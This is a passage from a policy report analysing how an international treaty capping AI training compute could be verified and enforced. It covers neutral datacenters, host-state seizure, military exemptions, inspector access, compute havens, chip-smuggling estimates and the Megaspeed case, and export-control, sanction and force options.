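Confidential computing on some existing chips could produce the commitments, as could special network equipment. Harack and colleagues think developers might have such off-chip devices ready in as little as several months. But no complete system of this kind exists. The neutral site would be an obvious target for spies because it handles both rivals' secrets, and it faces security problems with no publicly known robust solution.

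Training could also move to neutral or jointly owned sites. A state that left the agreement would then lose the chips it kept there, which would give it a reason to stay. States could build trust gradually. For example, two states could each move 10,000 H100-equivalents every six months and stop if the other did not follow.

Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources, but that rules for computing in national datacenters would need several years of preparation. A joint facility is therefore a reasonable early step, though states would learn little from it about the chips the others keep at home.

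### If the host seizes the site

Guards and treaty rights can't stop a determined host state from seizing a foreign-controlled datacenter. Harack and colleagues compare such a datacenter to an embassy, which the host can still take by force, and conclude that every scheme must account for this possibility.

If a host state expels inspectors, other states may have little time to respond. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in December 2002 and tested its first nuclear weapon almost four years later. A host that expelled inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run at the draft's cap the same day, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 117 days.

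Under the draft, a state leaving the agreement must give 12 months' notice and surrender or permanently disable its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government that seizes a site to train a forbidden model would be unlikely to obey these rules. Other members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the datacenter. Members would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression, but a nuclear-armed host might not keep that promise.

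Scher and colleagues mention several less violent options that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that can permanently disable each other's clusters, or require regular approval from several states for chips to keep working. They could also put important equipment in third countries, which could confiscate it if its owner left the agreement.

A remote switch would act fastest, but a mistake or a hacker could destroy computing power that hospitals and banks need. Shutting down chips by withholding a regular approval is easier to reverse. But if every state had to consent to each approval, any one of them could shut down the chips, so Harack and colleagues also consider voting rules that don't require unanimity.

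At a shared site, each partner could keep the right to erase the memory if the host attacked. The partners could also encrypt all output with two keys, one from each partner. If these protections worked, a host that seized the building would gain valuable chips but no readable models.

### A host that helps its own firm hide a run

American officials could help an American developer conceal a forbidden training run by giving the technical body false records and delaying visas for Chinese inspectors. Fines would then have little effect, because the American government would be collecting them from a company it was helping.

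Scher and colleagues would rely on evidence that the host does not control. Both leading powers would have inspectors on site and use their own intelligence services. Members would have to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. Employers could not enforce confidentiality agreements against whistleblowers. An engineer who exposed the run could leave the country with legal protection, if they got out in time.

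But the draft also lets the United States obstruct an investigation by vetoing a challenge inspection on its own territory, rejecting the proposed inspectors, or blocking an order from the technical body to switch off the chips. China could respond by refusing to approve declared American runs, or by acting alone. Other members would have even less influence, and could do little within the treaty if both powers agreed to ignore a violation.

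The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. With a similar rule and a larger council, neither the United States nor China could by itself protect its firms from inspection. States would still have to be willing to request inspections, and by 2025 no member of the convention had ever requested a challenge inspection.

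### Military work on the same chips

An army may use a covered cluster to forecast weather, analyse satellite images or plan operations. The draft applies to government datacenters as well as private ones, but lets sensitive sites give foreign inspectors less physical access, with more automated monitoring and stricter security. Scher and colleagues recognise that states with fewer sensitive sites might consider this unfair.

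The exception is also easy to abuse, because a host could declare a hall sensitive and then use it for forbidden training. Negotiators could limit how much computing power each state may place under lighter inspection. But a few thousand chips can reach the training cap within days, so a safe limit would be far below what most armed forces would want.

Ordinary training needs much more communication between chips than inference does, so the technical body could require slow connections in halls declared for inference. Inspectors might then be able to verify that a hall is not used for ordinary training by checking its cables, without reading any military data. Newer training methods reduce the need for fast connections, however, so this safeguard may weaken.

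Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI chips away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors see less of it. The neutral datacenter could check military jobs without revealing them. They also suggest studying datacenters in containers, which inspectors could verify before the armed forces moved them to secret locations. How to monitor a container after the move is still unsolved.

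Even these measures would govern only computing in datacenters. Harack and colleagues expect rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years of serious effort, because verification would require states to reveal too much about how the weapons behave.

### What a rival's inspectors may learn

The draft's ban on removing data offers little protection if the technical body later sends the same information abroad. One article requires the body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, without filtering. The body can also demand copies of partly trained and finished models. Read literally, these rules would entitle each government to the model weights of the other country's companies.

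Under another article, members will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Scher and colleagues presumably intended this rule to take precedence for model weights, but the treaty should say so. It should also exclude training data and code from automatic sharing, because a rival could use them to reproduce a model without receiving its weights.

Belfield would limit inspections to the largest clusters. Inspectors could examine randomly chosen chips or racks only to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment. They would learn little about the developer's methods, but would have to trust the equipment to report what the chips were doing. Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. AI companies could make the same objection.

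When human judgement is necessary, Harack and colleagues suggest showing assessors the most sensitive material early in their terms. The assessors could then do less sensitive work while their travel was still restricted, which would give the secrets time to go out of date. However, it would be hard to recruit good engineers for a job that limited their travel.

### Guaranteed access for a state without a facility

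Suppose Kenya joins the agreement but has no licensed facility. The draft agreement presumes that sales of AI chips between members will be approved, so Kenya could buy chips and build a facility. If it couldn't afford to, it would have to rent computing power abroad. Scher and colleagues see access to AI infrastructure as a reason for states to join, but their draft does not promise any member a fixed amount of access.

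Belfield's agency would have a duty to promote access and share benefits, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. He also cites a French proposal for a "1% AI" mechanism to fund computing infrastructure in developing countries. Neither would give Kenya a claim it could enforce when chips were scarce.

A treaty could instead give Kenya a fixed share of a joint facility. Five per cent of a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be 5,000, enough to complete a run of 10²³ FLOP in less than six hours. The host could still cut Kenya off during a dispute or give its jobs the lowest priority. Harack and colleagues propose several neutral sites in different countries so that no host can use a shutdown to extract concessions. Dividing Kenya's share between two of these sites would make its access safer, though inspectors would have more sites to monitor.

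Kenya would also need permission to use the chips for training in the monitored band. Under the draft, either the United States or China could refuse every run Kenya proposed. A guarantee would therefore have to cover approval as well as capacity, at least for routine work such as medical models that use only listed techniques.

### American conditions in the Gulf

The United States already attaches conditions to large AI sites abroad, although mainly to control who gets its technology. In May 2025 it announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi with the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The campus could eventually power 5 million H100-equivalents, at about 1,000 per megawatt. That is a quarter of what manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

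According to the Commerce Department's announcement, the Emirati company G42 would build the campus and American companies would operate its datacenters. The two governments would jointly regulate access to the computing power, which they reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. A White House fact sheet added that the UAE had promised to align its national security rules with American ones and prevent the diversion of American technology. The UAE also promised to build or finance datacenters in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own.

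In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. If these are as fast as the chips in a GB200 rack, each company could receive about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not specify in its announcement. The American remote-access rule of November 2026 also applies to datacenters in the Gulf.

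None of these published conditions limits the size of a training run or requires anyone to approve it. If a Gulf state seized a site, Washington could stop sending chips and retaliate against the state's investments in the United States. But the chips already at the site would keep working for years, unless the seizure cut off maintenance they needed.

In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would let a foreign government operate a datacenter in the kingdom under that government's own laws. Estonia already has a similar arrangement on a small scale. It keeps copies of government data in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement that makes the premises inviolable, much like an embassy. Such terms would help protect a facility in a third state from the host's courts and police for as long as the host respected them.

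Belfield thinks the UAE and Saudi Arabia might resent limits on their chip imports under a certification scheme. They may be more willing to accept American conditions as long as doing so gets them more chips than they could get otherwise.

### What the United States and China have agreed

By December 2026 the two countries had agreed to talk about AI but had not announced any agreement to limit training or inspect each other's datacenters. Scher and colleagues mention one earlier commitment, a 2024 agreement to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons.

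*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended a two-day summit in Washington in September 2026 without a formal AI agreement. The governments did announce a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement calls it AI.

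The governments were still developing the channel on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). They also planned to exchange best practices for testing advanced models. A week later, their leaders met in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. The United States had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

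After returning from Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work.

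Scher and colleagues describe a possible six-stage path to their treaty. The incident channel is part of the second stage, in which the two countries would also notify each other of major training runs and confidentially disclose the location and capacity of datacenters every year. In the third, they would test ways to verify chip use. Exchanging a list of their largest datacenters would be a modest next step, since each country's intelligence services can probably already find most of the other's.

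## States outside the agreement

An agreement to limit training binds only the states that join it. A compute haven is a state outside the agreement where developers can carry out large training runs without a licensed facility or approval. Strict rules elsewhere might push the most dangerous training into such states. Heim and Egan (2023) argued in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that a blanket ban on renting American chips to Chinese firms would similarly shift demand to less-regulated states.

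### What a haven needs

A haven needs AI chips, electricity to run them and engineers who can keep a large cluster working. It also needs a government willing to permit the work and customers, who can connect remotely from another continent.

A haven differs from two other gaps in an agreement because the operator has broken no local law and the government, which permits the activity, has broken no promise. A secret site inside a member state is illegal, so the police can close it once somebody finds it. A member that enforces weakly has at least promised to enforce, and the other members can demand inspections or withhold benefits until it does.

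Suppose a small state with cheap electricity rents 10,000 H100-equivalents to foreign developers. It meets the definition of a haven, but it can remain one only as long as it can import chips, spare parts and probably engineers.

China would be a different case if it stayed outside the agreement. It has its own chip factories, power stations, engineers and AI developers, so it doesn't need foreign customers. It might regulate training under its own laws, but other states could not check whether it enforced them.

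A datacenter in orbit is a more speculative case. Google announced a research project on the idea, Project Suncatcher, in 2025. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it, so an orbital datacenter would fall outside the agreement only if a non-member registered it. Even a member's satellite would be hard to inspect in orbit, so the agreement would have to require inspectors to examine the chips and fit monitoring equipment before launch.

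### What a developer would pay

The stricter the members' rules, the more a haven can charge:

most a developer would pay = value of the forbidden run − expected penalty at home

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 28 million H100-hours at 8-bit precision and half of full speed. Suppose an H100 normally rents for $3 an hour, so that the run costs $84 million, and suppose the run is worth $1 billion to the developer. If the members' cap were 10²⁷ FLOP, the developer could apply to train at home, so it would pay a haven no more than the normal price plus the cost of waiting for approval.

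Under the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same run is illegal in every member state. The developer would then pay up to $1 billion, or about $36 an hour, which is twelve times the ordinary price. Member states could lower that amount by punishing their own companies and citizens for training abroad. If the developer faced a 40% chance of a $2 billion penalty, it would pay at most $200 million. That is still more than twice the ordinary price, and a developer that moved its staff and assets to the haven could escape most of the penalty.

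Export controls have already created a premium on smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) suggests that chips smuggled into China could sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

### Would havens defeat the scheme?

Havens would make the scheme pointless if they could get enough chips and use them before other states responded, without anyone noticing or being able to stop them. Whether they could depends heavily on how large a training run they need. The table shows what a developer would need to finish a run in six months, assuming the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100.

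| Size of run | H100-equivalents | Power | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 64 | 0.06 megawatts | $2 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 6,400 | 6 megawatts | $200 million |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 64,000 | 64 megawatts | $2 billion |

Nothing could reliably stop a state outside the agreement from exceeding the draft treaty's training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, because 64 H100-equivalents are enough to do so and fit in one room. Such a model would not necessarily be dangerous, since at least 50 models had already exceeded the cap by mid-2025. But the danger would grow as better algorithms made it possible to train stronger models with the same amount of compute.

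A haven today would need thousands or tens of thousands of chips to match the leading models of 2026. Satellites could identify a site with 64,000 chips, but might not be able to identify one with 6,400. A haven that rents to foreigners also has to make itself known to potential customers, so other governments would probably hear of it too, though they would find it harder to learn what its customers were training.

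### How many chips get past export controls?

The best evidence on whether a haven could get the chips comes from China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, yet Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of the number of diverted chips. For the first, it collected allegations from indictments and news reports, which totaled almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled the total up on the assumption that outsiders had detected between 10% and 80% of the diverted chips, which gave about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell, and got about 700,000. Averaging the two produced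 a narrower range than either had alone, so the final range may look more precise than the evidence justifies.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built on that figure to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI also took its assumptions about dealers largely from CNAS, so if CNAS misjudged the number of dealers or their sales, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

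Customs records may also reflect chip smuggling to China through Malaysia. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in Epoch AI's list of cases. It doesn't prove smuggling, since customs offices can classify the same goods differently. But *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) also concludes that restricted chips reach China through Southeast Asia, as well as through purchases by universities, based on Chinese government records, trade data and company records.

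Even Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the number of smuggled chips is more than four times the 64,000 H100-equivalents needed for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in six months. But the smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers, so a state would have to gather a large share of them to train one model.

A small haven would probably be much less successful than China at smuggling in chips. China is a huge market, and selling restricted chips is legal there. Smugglers supplying China also faced export controls that did not include a register of where each chip was. Under the draft treaty, officials would track chips from the factory and notice sooner if some disappeared. This would make smuggling harder, but the tracking would have to work very well, because a leak of 0.3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025 would supply 60,000 H100-equivalents.

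### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, shows how quickly a newcomer can collect chips and how slowly governments may respond. In November 2023 it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, although it had no customers and no experience running a datacenter, according to *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026). It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. Two years later it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, according to *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026).

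Megaspeed installed many of these chips in Southeast Asian datacenters and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which were not allowed to buy them. The arrangement was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China.

American officials also suspect that some of the chips went to China. In an audit in late 2025, Nvidia found about 86,000 of them and could not find the other 50,000. It later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Grunewald calls the evidence of smuggling thinner than the evidence of the rentals. The dispute affects the national estimates, because Megaspeed's missing chips make up nearly two fifths of the diverted capacity in Epoch AI's list of allegations.

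The American investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but McGuire writes that the company kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. The Commerce Department did not move to add it to the Entity List until 23 November 2026. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) quotes the department's reason, a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six other firms were or would become involved in diverting chips.

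The countries where Megaspeed operated had not settled the matter either. Singapore's police had found no offence, though investigations continued. Malaysia's trade ministry was still working with customs to find out whether a local subsidiary had re-exported chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026).

The build-up attracted attention early, but the United States took about two years to blacklist the company. In that time, a haven with 64,000 H100-equivalents could complete four runs of 10²⁷ FLOP. An agreement could shorten the delay by requiring officials to act when chips go missing, without first having to prove where the chips went.

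Another warning sign is a small state claiming to house far more chips than it can power. Such a state is either building capacity quickly or sending the chips elsewhere. In a separate case involving the server maker Supermicro, a Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers. Grunewald points out that these would need more than 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand's datacenters have only a few hundred megawatts in total.

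### If China stayed outside

China already has enough chips to exceed every proposed run cap. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips they rent abroad, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Grunewald thinks that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. Members could cut off the rented chips quickly, but the smuggled ones are already in China.

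According to ChinaTalk, most of China's computing power comes from chips that Chinese companies make and chips they rent abroad. Domestic production matters most if China stays outside the agreement, because limits on exports of finished chips cannot restrict it. China would still have far less computing power than the rest of the world, with 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of a global total of about 20 million.

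Suppose the largest Chinese datacenter had a tenth of the capacity of the largest American one. A training run that took ten days in the American datacenter would take 100 days in the Chinese one. That would be a serious handicap in an open race. It would matter much less under an agreement that China had not joined, because American companies would have stopped training above the cap, and Chinese companies could overtake them by continuing, even slowly.

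Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues therefore treat both countries as essential members of the agreement.

The argument that training would move to havens outside the agreement is very strong if China or the United States stays out, and considerably weaker if both join. A handful of companies do the hardest steps in making chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. If Taiwan and the Netherlands also joined, a small haven would have no obvious source of new chips in large numbers, and its existing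 chips would wear out within several years.

### The American rule of November 2026

The US remote-access rule of November 2026 is the closest thing so far to a measure against compute havens. It requires a licence for chips going to datacenters that provide a lot of compute to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will review applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use, because they do not pose the same threat to national security.

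The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports, so a local developer now needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same country can receive without one.

Under the provision most relevant to havens, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the export-control system. A state that profits from evasion could therefore lose trade unrelated to AI.

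Even so, the rule would leave large gaps in a training cap. A datacenter can provide about 760 H100-equivalents to Chinese companies without crossing the threshold, enough to complete a run at the draft treaty's cap in about 15 days. The rule also does not limit what companies from other countries may train. McGuire considers the rule a positive step but notes that export controls still do not prohibit sales of AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. Morrison Foerster expects some of the rule's statements about earlier datacenter deals to be open to challenge.

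### Limiting chips and rented computing

Export limits on chips work best against small states that cannot make their own. They cost members sales and give excluded states a reason to develop a chip industry. Enforcement is also difficult. Fortune (2026) reports that the United States announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for smuggling semiconductor technology to China, but that the smuggling continued. That sum is less than a tenth of what Megaspeed spent on chips.

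If a state already has enough chips, export limits won't constrain it until those chips wear out. For a large state, controls on chipmaking equipment matter more, because chips last only a few years, but a factory can keep producing them for much longer. McGuire expects Congress to pass stronger controls on this equipment by the end of 2026. One such bill, the MATCH Act, would ban exports of an important class of ASML's machines to China.

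A ban on remote access would stop outsiders from renting chips in member states, but Heim and Egan point out that it would also sacrifice the oversight that renting allows. An operator can see how much compute a customer uses and can switch it off at any time, whereas a government loses control of a chip once it is sold. They also expected a blanket ban to take business from American cloud companies and encourage China to develop its own capacity.

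Members could let outsiders rent chips in licensed facilities under the same cap and approval rules as everyone else. Most foreign customers would then have no reason to use a haven outside the agreement, leaving it with those who wanted to break the cap. This would not help against a haven that owned its chips, but the haven would have fewer paying customers, and the remaining ones would look more suspicious.

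### Closing members' markets

Member states could ban the sale of access to models trained in a haven. This would make a forbidden run less valuable without members having to find the chips. If a run was worth $1 billion to a developer and 70% of that came from member states, the most the developer would pay for it would fall to $300 million.

Excluding models would deprive members' own businesses of some good ones, and officials might exclude models by mistake or to protect domestic firms. To decide fairly, officials would need evidence of how each model was trained. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found "fingerprints" of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Chinese models. If the method is reliable, it might identify the type of chip, but the type alone would not show how much compute the developer used or where the chips were.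 Members could require developers to prove that a model was legal before selling it, for example with an approval number and records from a licensed facility.

A closed market would not deter a developer that wanted the model for its own research, for an army or for customers outside the agreement. It would also have little effect on a company that planned to give the model away.

### Rewards, sanctions and force

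Scher and colleagues expect most states to join once they understand the risks, and would encourage them by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Belfield similarly proposes tying chip imports to certified regulation. Offering benefits is less likely than making threats to start a conflict, but members have to supply the chips, and states may stay out to bargain for more.

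The more a state outside the agreement earns from hosting AI chips, the more it would cost to persuade it to join. Ten thousand H100-equivalents running all year would earn about $260 million at $3 per chip-hour. If developers paid $36 per chip-hour for forbidden runs, the income would rise to about $3.2 billion. Few developers would pay that much, but a very strict cap would push prices up and make it more expensive to persuade states to join.

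Sanctions reduce the haven's income from other sources. They also hurt members' exporters and the haven's ordinary citizens, and they are weakest against a large economy that members depend on. Disagreement within a single government can delay them. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) relays Axios reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick resisted limits on remote access because he feared more trade tension with China, and that his department delayed action for a year despite pressure from the Treasury.

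The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines these measures in an escalating response. Members would withhold chips and the means of making them, then use sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they would disrupt the project, possibly through sabotage or an attack on the datacenter. Scher and colleagues believe that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring other potential developers into the agreement or suppress their work enough to remove the threat.

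That is plausible for a large site in a small state. But an attack could kill people and start a war, and a nuclear-armed state might be impossible to coerce safely. Force is also badly suited to enforcing a cap as low as the draft's. Members would have to find a room with 64 H100-equivalents in a country that refused inspectors, and justify an attack over a model that might be weaker than many already in use. A threat of force would be easier to defend if it applied only to much larger runs or to clear evidence of a dangerous project.

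### After a haven publishes its weights

All these measures work best before training ends. Once someone publishes a model's weights, people anywhere can copy them, and closing the datacenter does not remove those copies. Grunewald reports that Chinese financing filings indicate that Moonshot, which has released the weights of several Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers in China. Moonshot disputes the filings. Whatever chips it used, a ban on its online service would not stop an American company from running a copy it had already downloaded.

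Members could still make it illegal to run or modify a forbidden model, and licensed facilities could refuse to host it, but the ban would be hard to enforce on small clusters elsewhere. Developers could also improve the model with further training, some of it below the draft treaty's approval threshold of 10²² FLOP. A single published model could therefore cause the problem the rules were meant to prevent in every member state, even if developers there had complied.
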